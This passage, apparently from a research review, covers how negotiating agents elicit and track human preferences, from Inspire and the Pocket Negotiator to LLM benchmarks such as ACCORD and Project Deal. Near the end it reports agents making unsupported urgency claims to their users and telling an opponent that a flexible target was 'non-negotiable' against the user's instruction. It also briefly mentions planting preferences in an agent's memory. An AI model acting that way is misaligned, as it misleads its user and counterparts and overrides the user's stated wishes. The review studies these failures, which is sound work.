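Students who ranked the issues correctly also estimated their importance more accurately. Among those with all five rankings correct, students given bar charts were significantly more accurate than those given circles. A circle with half the diameter of another has a quarter of the area, so it could mean that an issue was half or a quarter as important. The average error changed by about ten points depending on which reading the researchers took as correct, so part of the error came from the ambiguous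 chart, not from careless reading.

Earlier Inspire negotiations suggest how much such errors matter for a single deal. Participants received their client's priorities in words and charts, without numbers. The scores they gave their deals were right on average, but the differences from the client's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points out of 100. The researchers reported that these differences were normally distributed, which would mean that nearly a third of the participants were wrong by more than 15 points.

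In the later experiments, the errors also affected how students understood the bargaining. The researchers classified each move as a concession, a retreat or neither, once using the student's points and once using the musician's. When they measured the circles by area, the two classifications agreed for 93% of moves among students with at least four correct rankings, but for only 83% among those with two or three. With bars, the figures were 86% and 82%, which was not a significant difference. A student with the wrong points could therefore reward the other side for a supposed concession that made the deal worse for the musician.

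The final deals varied less than these errors might suggest. Judged by the musician's preferences, the most accurate students did better than the least accurate, but the differences between neighbouring groups were mostly not significant, possibly because many pairs settled on the same few compromises. Five of the 240 possible deals made up half of the agreements with circles and nearly 60% of those with bars, so a student with the wrong points could still reach one of these deals. The result also depended on how tough the other side was.

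These experiments tested how well people can turn a description of preferences into numbers. A bakery owner rating their own lease has no chart to misread, but also no written description to consult.

### From interests to issues

The Pocket Negotiator, developed at Delft University of Technology, starts with the reasons behind a user's demands. Negotiation theorists distinguish between a position, which is what someone demands, and an interest, which is why they want it. If a job candidate insists on a four-day week, that is a position, and the interest may be spending time with their children. Working from home might also serve that interest. An agent given only the position could turn down a full-time job that allows working from home, even though the candidate would have liked it.

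*An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* (Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2017) explains the program using the example of a job negotiation. The user first moves sliders to show the relative importance of interests such as family life, and ticks the issues that affect each interest. In the example, family life depends on salary, working hours, working from home and having a permanent contract. The user then sets more sliders to show how much each of these issues matters to family life. The program's built-in model of job negotiations specifies how well each value of an issue serves each interest.

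If wₙ is the weight of interest n, w(n,i) is the weight of issue i within that interest, and uᵢ(n,bᵢ) is how well the value bᵢ serves the interest, the utility of a bid b is

U(b) = Σₙ wₙ Σᵢ w(n,i) · uᵢ(n,bᵢ)

Most bidding strategies expect one weight for each issue and one score for each value, so the program regroups the sum:

wᵢ′ = Σₙ wₙ · w(n,i)

uᵢ′(bᵢ) = Σₙ wₙ · w(n,i) · uᵢ(n,bᵢ) / wᵢ′

Suppose a candidate gives family life a weight of 0.6 and income 0.4. Family life depends 70% on hours and 30% on salary, while income depends 10% on hours and 90% on salary. The weight of hours is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the weight of salary is 0.54. If a four-day week is best for family life and worst for income, its score is 0.42/0.46, or about 0.91. If a five-day week is the reverse, it scores about 0.09.

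Jonker and colleagues expect people to work out what they want as they use the program, so the user can look at the resulting issue weights, go back to the interests and move the sliders again.

The original and regrouped functions provably give every bid the same utility because the wᵢ′ in the denominator cancels out, so the conversion loses nothing that the user entered. However, the program treats slider positions as exact numbers, and the user may have meant them only as rough comparisons.

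The additive formula can also overvalue options that serve the same interest. If either a four-day week or working from home would give the candidate enough time with the children, getting one makes the other much less valuable. The formula still counts both in full, so an agent might give up salary to get both. Someone also has to prepare the model for each kind of negotiation. The researchers chose the interests for the job example after a study of young IT specialists, and their editor for creating new models requires a good understanding of utility functions.

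In a test of the program, participants negotiated against the same software opponent, half with the program's support and half without. Jonker and colleagues report that those with support obtained at least as much utility in most cases, but they give no figures. Aydoğan and Jonker evaluated the bidding advice in more detail in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes* and found that it led to better results. Neither result shows that the sliders capture people's preferences correctly, because the first experiment used the same preference profiles with and without support, and the second concerned only the bidding.

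The Delft group had earlier studied other ways to ask people about their preferences. In *Multi-angle view on preference elicitation for negotiation support systems* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2008), 32 people ranked holidays using several techniques, including a navigation task and scoring by feeling. The researchers applied a lexicographic ordering to the answers, which compares two options on the most important issue and considers the next issue only if they tie. This method needs no points or weights. But if the bakery owner cared most about rent, it would rank €400 for 24 months without insurance above €450 for six months with it, however much the owner disliked the other terms.

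Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) point out in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* that the numbers in most preference models may not match the way users think about their preferences. If so, some of the errors in Inspire may come from asking users for points, and those errors would remain even if users were more careful.

### Correcting a default

People may find it easier to correct an answer than to produce one. *Acquiring user tradeoff strategies and preferences for negotiating agents* (Luo, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes a program built on this idea for students renting accommodation. It asks how much the student minds moving and how much spare time they have, then suggests which two issues to trade against each other. If the student minds moving, it suggests considering a home farther away in return for a lower rent. If the student doesn't mind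 moving and has enough time, it suggests trading rent against the length of the contract, because they can take a short, expensive let while looking for something cheaper.

Suppose the program suggests rent and distance. It draws a straight line from £380 a month beside the university to £200 a month a 30-minute walk away, so by default every £30 off the rent adds five minutes of walking. Then, playing the estate agency, it offers to reduce the rent from £380 to £350 and asks for the longest walk the student would accept in return. If the answer is 14 minutes instead of five, the program moves the £350 point and redraws the line on either side of it. It asks similar questions about reductions to £290 and £230, and the student can also drag any other point.

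The finished curve shows the student's limits, but some deals on it are better than others. In the last stage, the student uses four sliders to show how satisfying each part of the curve is. The student might be fully satisfied between £260 and £320 a month and gradually less satisfied outside that range, because cheaper rooms are too far away and more expensive ones strain the budget.

Forty students and researchers tried the program, including eight who had helped to improve earlier versions. On average, they needed 4.3 interactions (answers, adjustments or button presses) to choose the issues, 8.4 to shape the curve and 6.4 to set the levels of satisfaction. Most participants agreed that the program was helpful and easy to use.

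Luo and colleagues compare the 14.8 interactions in the last two stages with the 121 answers needed to rate every combination of 11 rents and 11 distances. This is a large reduction, but it covers only one pair of issues. The van lease has three pairs, and a negotiation with ten issues has 45.

The researchers counted a result as accurate if the user was satisfied with it, and argued that no objective standard was available because people's trade-offs differ. The Inspire experiments show that this test is weak, because more than three quarters of the students submitted at least one wrong ranking even though they too could revise their points before submitting them.

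The starting line may also influence the result. A student who leaves part of it unchanged may agree with it or may have tired of the task. Luo and colleagues chose a straight line because it treats both issues as equally important, but they did not test other defaults. Starting half of the participants with a curved line would have shown how much their final answers depended on the default.

### Asking for a range

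Lang, Schryen and Fink (2012), in *Elicitating, Modeling, and Processing Uncertain Human Preferences for Software Agents*, asked people for three prices instead of one. The first was the least they would accept for a laptop if they had to sell it immediately, the second was what they would normally pay, and the third was the most they would pay if they were eager to buy it immediately. The program combined the answers into a triangular fuzzy number. If the three prices are a, b and c, every price x gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

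(x − a)/(b − a) for prices from a to b

(c − x)/(c − b) for prices from b to c

The degree represents how well a price matches the person's sense of what the item is worth. It is 1 at the normal price and 0 outside the range. Unlike probabilities, the degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total.

The laptops varied in eight features, such as memory, battery life and warranty, with two options for each. Participants first valued a basic laptop and then gave three prices for each improvement. They also valued a faster processor combined with more memory, and a well-known brand combined with a longer warranty. Of the 493 people who started the survey, 210 finished it, and the researchers kept 151 sets of answers after removing inconsistent or implausible ones.

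On average, the range ran from 26% below the normal price to 30% above it. Recent buyers gave narrower ranges, but people who scored well on a computer quiz did not. The ranges may overstate how unsure people were about a laptop's value, because someone who knows exactly what one is worth to them might still accept less in an emergency or pay more to have it immediately. The form also required three different prices, so nobody could express complete certainty.

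Many answers did not fit an additive utility function. For the processor and memory, 86 people valued the combination at less than the sum of the two improvements, 38 at more and 27 at exactly the sum. For the brand and warranty, the numbers were 102, 31 and 18. Rounding or carelessness could explain some of these differences. But Lang and colleagues had expected most people to value the faster processor more with extra memory, so a designer's guess about which issues reinforce each other may also be wrong.

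Participants then chose one laptop from each of ten pairs, with no prices shown. In each pair, one laptop was better on some features and the other was better on the same number of others. The program predicted the choices from the earlier answers, once using the full ranges and once using only the normal prices. The average error was 40% with the ranges and 42% with the normal prices, a statistically significant but small difference. Even after dozens of questions, neither method predicted these close choices much better than random guessing, which would have given an error of 50%.

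The ranges added so little because of how the method compares fuzzy numbers. It treats two symmetric ranges with the same middle price as equal, however wide they are. The additional prices matter only if a range is lopsided, and the predictions did improve most for people with lopsided ranges. Ordinary probability could use the same information. If someone answers €90, €100 and €140, a triangular probability distribution based on those prices has a mean of €110, which an agent could use instead of €100 when choosing between offers. Lang and colleagues did not test this or any other alternative to fuzzy sets.

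In a second experiment, agents used each model to negotiate with ten simulated retailers for each of 103 participants, who then compared the resulting laptops. Participants preferred the result from the ranges 433 times and the one from the single prices 456 times, and had no preference 141 times. The additional questions therefore did not detectably improve the deals, at least in this simple negotiation.

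### More realistic simulated users

Simulated users would be more realistic if they made some random mistakes, but in Inspire the mistakes tended to cluster by student. If mistakes in the five rankings had been independent, then at the observed error rates only about 9% of students would have got all five right, and fewer than 1% would have got all five wrong. The actual figures were 22% and 7%. Evidently some students were much more careful than others, or had understood the instructions better.

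A simulated user's accuracy should therefore stay the same from one question to the next. The simulated user should also be more likely to make some mistakes than others, such as overlooking that two issues are equally important or that a middle value is best. An agent can't always correct such mistakes by asking again, because a user who has misunderstood a question may give the same wrong answer each time. It may work better for the agent to show the user two complete deals and ask whether it has ranked them correctly, as Inspire's check on packages allows.

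Close choices are especially difficult for agents that select questions by their value of information, because these agents have reason to ask about bids that are nearly equal. In the laptop experiment, people's choices between such options disagreed with the values they had given 40% of the time. Some of these disagreements may have arisen because the model combined the values wrongly, not because people answered mistakenly. But in the household energy example, an error rate of 30% was enough to make a question worthless.

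Real users can also give up. More than half of the people who started the laptop survey did not finish it, and fewer than a third gave usable answers. A customer making a real purchase might be more patient, but an agent still has to handle a user who stops halfway. Subtracting a bother cost for each question does not capture this, because the simulated user still answers every question.

Recorded answers from people would be a more demanding test than invented errors. The Inspire records contain both the students' points and the musician's preferences those points were meant to express. An agent could negotiate once using a student's points and once using the true preferences. Scoring both deals by the true preferences would show how much the student's mistakes reduced utility.

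## What if preferences form or change during the negotiation?

The Inspire experiments could measure students' errors because the musician's preferences had been written down beforehand. The methods for estimating preferences and choosing questions similarly assume that the user has a true utility function before the talks, that it stays the same throughout, and that each answer reveals a little more of it. Many psychologists doubt that this describes people facing an unfamiliar decision. Simon et al. (2008) cite a substantial literature finding that people are often unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones, and change them while deciding.

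### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes three views of what people do when they state a preference. In the first, preferences exist whether or not anyone measures them, like body temperature, but people can misreport them. In the second, people simply know their preferences, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people construct their preferences when asked. Models that add random noise to a user's answers take the body-temperature view. Slovic argues that construction fits the evidence better for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

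Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a fairly safe bet and a long shot with a bigger prize, both worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95. The long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

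Students chose the safe bet about half the time. If their choices and prices reflected the same utilities, they would have asked a higher price for the bet they had chosen. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Carelessness can't explain this difference, because random slips hiding a stable preference should have made the two kinds of reversal about equally common in these data. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little. To choose between bets, they compare them feature by feature and give more weight to the chance of winning.

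Real money didn't remove the effect either. In another experiment, 14 men played the bets for money and gave every answer three times, with reminders of what they had said before. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. In a transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a man three times chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. The man would be 150 points poorer, and the cycle could start again. After interviewers explained such inconsistencies to the eleven, nine changed some answers, while two insisted that their original answers were how they really felt.

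Reversals also occur without gambles. Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

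Magra and colleagues' negotiating agent asks which of two bids the user prefers, while Luo and colleagues' program asks for a number, such as how long a walk would cancel out a cut in rent. If people give their most important issue more weight when choosing than when filling in a number, the two programs could build different utility functions for the same person. Asking more questions in the same format wouldn't remove the difference.

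According to Slovic, however, economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The algorithms' assumption of stable preferences may well hold for a courier firm that leases vans every month, but it may not hold for a bakery leasing its second van.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare asking about such preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers it. They propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction, and say it should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A negotiating agent has both purposes, because it has to help the owner work out what to want and predict whether the owner will sign. It could ask about the same trade-off in two formats and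 show the owner any conflict between the answers, which averaging them would hide.

### How offers change what people want

Bargaining can change how people value a deal. In *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004), participants played a student or a financial aid officer and exchanged proposals face to face about a student loan. They came to like a proposal more if they had made or accepted it. Dissonance theory predicts this because it holds that people adjust their attitudes to match their actions.

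Reactive devaluation means valuing a proposal less because the other side made it (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*). In the loan study, the officers devalued the proposals they received but the students didn't, so an agent shouldn't assume that its user will always discount an opponent's offer. When both tendencies operate, exchanging offers can push the two sides apart even as the terms get closer.

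The researchers also varied whether participants rated proposals beforehand and whether they could talk briefly before the first offers. *Dynamic Valuation* reports that these steps affected how liking shifted, how often participants agreed and how satisfied they were afterwards. A questionnaire before the talks may therefore change how a user reacts to offers as well as record what the user wants. But the participants made their own proposals, and it is unclear whether users would grow attached to proposals their agents made.

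Offers may also create a sense of entitlement. Gimpel tested this in 2005 (*Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*) with students who negotiated with a software landlord over a tenancy's monthly rent, a lift and a balcony. For one group every offer included a lift, and for another none did. For two more groups, every offer or no offer included a balcony. The remaining terms varied largely at random. A second landlord then offered all the students the same contract, and they stated how much lower the rent would have to be to make up for losing the lift or the balcony.

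| Landlord's offers | Students | Average rent cut for losing the lift | Average rent cut for losing the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a lift | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never a lift | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen a lift in every offer asked for more than twice as much compensation to give it up as students whose offers had never included one. For the balcony, the ratio was eight to one. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences for the other feature were not.

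However, the groups were small, and the only reward was a lottery prize that didn't depend on the students' answers. The figures are also noisy: the average for the lift was nearly twice as high in the third group as in the fourth, although neither had been led to expect a lift. The students may also have taken the offers as evidence of what flats normally include, in which case they learned something about the market and their preferences may not have changed.

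Gimpel finds a further hint of changing preferences in Inspire's records. In one set of negotiations, 60.2% of the agreements were inefficient by the preferences users had entered at the start, yet only 20.8% of negotiators accepted the improvements the system then proposed. Changed preferences could explain the refusals, but so could tiredness, reluctance to admit that the first deal was poor, or errors in the original points.

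### A utility function that moves

Few negotiation models let the user's preferences change during the negotiation. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) handles complicated utility functions but leaves changing preferences to future work. Gimpel cites two single-issue game-theoretic models, by Compte and Jehiel and by Li, in which each offer a player receives can shift the reference point the player uses to judge later offers. Gimpel extends the idea to several issues with a graphical example, in which a negotiator rejects an offer that, under her original preferences, she would have valued more than her own last demand.

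A simple formula can show the mechanism for the van lease:

uₜ(ω) = u(ω) − λ Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, eᵢ(rᵢ) − eᵢ(ωᵢ))

Here u is the original additive utility, rᵢ is the value the owner has come to expect on issue i, and λ sets how much a disappointment lowers utility. With the original weights and scores and λ = 1.5, the company's first offer of €500 for 12 months with insurance is worth 0.35. This is below the reservation value of 0.4, so the agent refuses. The company then offers €450 for six months without insurance, which is worth 0.6 by the original function. But if the owner has come to expect the terms of the first offer, losing the insurance subtracts a further 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The new offer is then worth 0.3, and the owner would rather keep the old van.

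The first offer can raise the owner's expectations only if the owner sees it. An agent that negotiated without showing the owner the offers would avoid this effect, but the owner would also learn nothing from them. Gimpel suggests that support systems warn users about the effect and ask about their preferences again before proposing improvements at the end of the negotiation. If the change in preferences is temporary, the system should wait a considerable time before proposing improvements.

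### An early answer stored as certain

Suppose the bakery's agent asks about contract length before the talks. The owner says six months is best and 24 months is worst, and the agent records scores of 1 and 0 as certain. During the talks, the company mentions that its 24-month contracts include a replacement van during repairs. The owner loses a day's deliveries whenever the van breaks down, so would now reverse the two scores. The agent doesn't ask again, and the company makes two final offers.

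| Final offer | Utility by the stored answer | Utility by the owner's present view |
|---|---|---|
| €450, 6 months, no insurance | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| €450, 24 months, insurance | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The agent agrees to the six-month contract. The owner still has to sign, and refuses because keeping the old van is worth 0.4, which is more than the contract is worth. A deal worth 0.8 was available earlier but no longer is.

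Once the agent has recorded the answer as certain, it calculates that asking again has a value of exactly zero, so it won't ask and discover the mistake. If it had instead allowed a 10% chance that the owner's view had reversed, agreeing to the six-month contract would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and agreeing to the longer one 0.53. Asking first would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, minus the value lost by bothering the owner, so the agent should ask if that loss is below 0.04. If the chance of a reversal were above 20%, the agent should choose the longer contract even without asking.

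The agent would need some basis for that probability. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of assistants that serve the same person over a long period, links changes in preference to events in the user's life, so an event can imply a new preference before the user mentions it. News about the replacement van could similarly prompt the agent to ask a question. Waiting for the user to announce a change is less reliable, because the user may not notice it. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two year-long studies of graduating students looking for full-time jobs, who thought their preferences had been more consistent than they were.

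A language-model agent may keep acting on a user's earlier answer after the user has corrected it. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user's request changed. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of replaced or withdrawn information in the conversations increased. In a separate test, having the agent keep an explicit record of the requirements that still applied raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467.

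### Which changes should the agent follow?

The bakery owner in the example still wanted to keep deliveries running, but learned a fact that changed which contract served that aim better. There is little argument against an agent following a change like this. But the fact came from the opponent, so the agent should first check that the replacement van is in the written contract.

Users may also discover new requirements when they see concrete proposals, as Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) note in *Let's Have a Conversation*. An owner who has never thought about a refrigerated van, for example, can't list it as a requirement. In the paper's simulations of planning school start times, an assistant found the user's best schedule 65% of the time through conversation, but only 17% in a single exchange. The simulated users had fixed utility functions, so the gain came from drawing out existing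 preferences, not from forming new ones.

The agent should normally follow a newly discovered preference, because the user now holds it. But the agent helped to create it by choosing what to mention. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher MacLean about doctors who explain treatments to patients. If patients construct their preferences during the explanation, the doctor is helping to build them, and should do so consciously but without dominating. MacLean offers no simple guidelines for this, but a negotiating agent could at least mention the price of refrigeration along with its benefits, and ask what the owner would give up for it.

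What an agent should do is less clear when a user adjusts to what is attainable. Slovic sees some wisdom in managing one's own preferences, and quotes the Talmud's answer that the rich are those content with their portion. On this view, an owner who has accepted €450 a month is better off, and an agent that keeps pressing for €400 is pursuing something the owner no longer wants. But the company may have caused the adjustment merely by refusing to go lower. If the agent then raises its score for €450, the company's refusal has changed the owner's utility function, and the agent will concede more elsewhere to keep a rent that the owner only tolerates.

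The agent can avoid much of this problem by keeping its bidding target separate from its scores. It can relax the target to €450 while still scoring €400 as better, so it will detect if the cheaper rent becomes available again.

There is also dispute about what to conclude when the user says that €450 now seems a good price and not merely an acceptable one. If the user is reducing dissonance, they like the price more because they gave in, so their liking it is a poor reason to accept it. Lee and Holyoak (2024) discuss evidence that such shifts also occur while people are still deciding. In a model they describe, people start with imprecise values and make them more accurate by thinking about options that are close together. If that model is right, the later answer deserves more weight than the earlier one. The agent can't tell from the answer alone which explanation applies, but it has more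 reason to trust a shift that happened while the user was weighing the options than one that followed a concession.

An agent has reason to hesitate when framing or pressure sways the user. A user who rejects a bid from the company after rating the same terms highly before the talks may be showing reactive devaluation. The agent can point to the earlier rating, describe the terms differently and, if the deadline allows, ask again later. It should not follow the old rating without telling the user. The user may have learned something about the terms from the company's willingness to offer them, and has the right to change their mind. Two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants stood by their answers after hearing every argument against them, and an agent has no authority to overrule such a person. But a user who gives in to a false deadline may regret it the next day, and an agent that obeys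 at once gives the opponent a reason to invent deadlines.

*CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with telling real changes of preference from planted ones, counts only what the user says as evidence of a preference. That rule would stop a leasing company from inserting a preference into an agent's memory, but not from persuading the user, who would then repeat the preference sincerely. The user's own agent can also apply pressure. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that agents made unsupported claims of urgency to their users.

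### Testing language-model agents on changing preferences

*ACCORD* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can handle preferences that don't all exist at the start. It has 100 shopping tasks, in a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and 100 travel tasks with two to four bookings each. Another language model plays the user, following written rules for four kinds of preference:

- The user withholds a firm preference, such as a shoe size, until the agent asks about it.
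- A flexible preference still earns partial credit if the agent doesn't satisfy it.
- An unachievable preference, such as a flavour the store doesn't sell, has a fallback that the user reveals only when the agent reports the problem.
- A triggered preference appears only when the agent mentions the relevant feature.

The five models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the five models under the standard prompt, counting only tasks that the agents completed. A score of 1 means the agent fully satisfied the preference.

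| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

*ACCORD* concludes that triggered preferences are the hardest, followed by unachievable ones. That order holds for shopping, but in travel three of the five models did worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones. Scores for flexible preferences look high partly because models still earn credit when they miss one.

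The agents rarely consulted the user while shopping. Four of the five sent an average of about one to three messages per completed task, although each task involved nearly five preferences. DeepSeek-V3.2's median was zero messages. A second prompt required the agents to decide before every step whether to ask the user about an uncertainty, but it did not consistently improve results. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%, because it used up its conversation limit on questions.

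The very low scores for triggered preferences in shopping should be read with some caution. The 100 tasks contained only about 35 such preferences, and each was for a niche feature that the agent had to name before the user would react. The user deflected general questions. In travel, the agent could look through about 14 options per booking, so it had a better chance of mentioning the right feature, and the scores were higher.

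The simulated users also didn't form or change any preferences, because the script contained every triggered wish and fallback from the start. The test therefore measured whether agents could uncover them. It gave full credit for a fallback, which assumes that a user who settles for vanilla is as happy as one who gets strawberry. That assumption is in dispute when people adjust to what they can get. And because the tasks had no opponent, an agent could take "unavailable" at face value. In a negotiation, the leasing company may say that €400 is impossible when it would simply prefer not to agree to it.

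## How well do language-model agents bargain from instructions in words?

The agents in *ACCORD* had no utility function for their users and worked from what the users wrote, as most language-model agents do. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares such agents with older designs, notes that a classic negotiating agent has an explicit utility function, while a language-model agent's is often only implicit in the prompt that instructs it.

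A prompt is easy to write and can express wishes that no additive function can, such as the bakery owner's wish for a long contract only if it comes with insurance. But a short instruction leaves out most of what the earlier methods estimate. For example, the owner might write, "Lease us a van at a good rent. We don't want to be tied in for long, and we'd like insurance."

The instruction indicates which end of each scale is better, but not how much each issue matters, how good the middle values are, or when the owner would rather keep the old van. The table shows three final offers from the company and three owners who could all have written that instruction. The owners share the scores used earlier and differ only in their weights for rent, length and insurance.

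| Final offer | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | Weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400, 24 months, no insurance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| €450, 6 months, no insurance | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| €450, 12 months, insurance | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Each owner should sign a different contract. With a reservation value of 0.4, two of them would prefer no deal to the first offer, and one would prefer no deal to the second. An agent that considers the three owners equally likely should accept the third offer, for an expected utility of 0.66. If it first asked which issue matters most, its expected utility would rise by 0.14 to 0.80.

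A language model might well accept the third offer or ask that same question. But it has no explicit set of possible utility functions, so it doesn't calculate the 0.14 or compare it with the bother to the owner. Designers can add a procedure for this, as in *Value of Information*, but the experiments below mostly test agents without one.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test with real goods and real users. For one week in December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each person, for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without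 consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, counted, and participants learned which it was after judging the results of all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, for a total of just over $4,000.

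Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the two markets where some participants had Opus and others had Haiku, those with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Forty-four items sold in both of these markets with a different model selling each time, and they sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller. Across all four markets, after allowing for the models on both sides, having Opus as the seller raised the price by an estimated $2.68, and having Opus as the buyer lowered it by an estimated $2.45. Each difference is more than a fifth of the median price of $12. One seller got $65 for a broken folding bike with Opus and $38 from the same buyer with Haiku.

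Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. When surveyed, they saw their results from all four markets but didn't yet know how the markets differed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by the two models averaged 4.05 and 4.06.

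The bargaining style people asked for made no measurable difference either. Some wanted a friendly agent, while one told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Buyers who asked for it paid no less. The sample was small, though. An aggressive instruction changed the chance of selling an item by an estimated 5 percentage points, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include an effect twice as large.

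Prices also only partly measure how well these agents served their users. One participant mainly wanted to seem nice to colleagues and avoid haggling, so a low selling price may have suited that person. Anthropic had no utility function for any participant, and its price comparisons show a loss only for people who mainly wanted money.

In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately from so little information. But the value of a deal depends on more than taste, and a second identical snowboard is worth much less than the first. Asking the user one question before the purchase would have revealed the problem, but the experiment's rules didn't allow it. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way outside an experiment.

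### One goal, many instructions

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) examines a case in which many people with the same goal write different instructions, the reverse of the van example, where one instruction fits three different owners. Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write a "strategic playbook" for agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry, one as the buyer and one as the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal divided $4,000 between them. Participants earned a bonus that grew with their agents' share, and they could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their text.

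The results varied at least as much as when people bargained over the car themselves, even though everyone had the same objective and differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results. The content of the prompts, represented numerically, accounted for about 63% of the variation. The prompt writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Switching to a better model made little difference.

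Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent in line with one's own objective. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) tested prompts on a much larger scale in an open competition. The competition took ideas, such as the value of warmth, from research on human negotiators. By a later count, it comprised 182,812 negotiations between agents using prompts written by 286 people. Its results also suggested that the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on how agents fared.

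Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this, but the two experiments varied different things. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in much the same way, and the analysis compared only aggressive instructions with the rest. In the car experiment, people wrote the whole strategy themselves. An interview may protect users who would otherwise write poor instructions, but neither study tested this. A direct test would interview half of the participants and have the other half write their own instructions.

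### A description or a conversation

An agent can also talk to its user during the negotiation. Pan and colleagues tested this in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, the agent received a full written description of the user's preferences and then bargained alone. In the other, it had no description but could consult a simulated user before the first offer and at any point afterwards.

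Agents that could consult a user obtained 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user talked only before the first offer, and there was no gain when the user never said anything of substance.

The agents working alone had all the relevant information in their prompts, so the gain did not come from knowing the user's preferences better. It was largest in games about a single sum of money, at 36% for the price of a good and 26% for dividing $100. It was close to zero in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where a good result depends on finding trades that suit both sides. Agents with users made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents working alone, and generally conceded in smaller steps. The simulated users seem mainly to have made their agents bargain harder, and a real user who is less willing to haggle might not have the same effect.

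The conversations also made agents more likely to tell the other side that a flexible wish was a fixed limit. They did so in 17% of negotiations with a user, compared with 3% without. One simulated user described a figure as a strong target, not a hard minimum, and asked the agent not to invent a stricter one. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". In user-model terms, it had turned a weight into a reservation value, which could lose the user a deal they would have been glad to accept, although such misstatements hardly affected the average payout.

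### When a budget becomes a target

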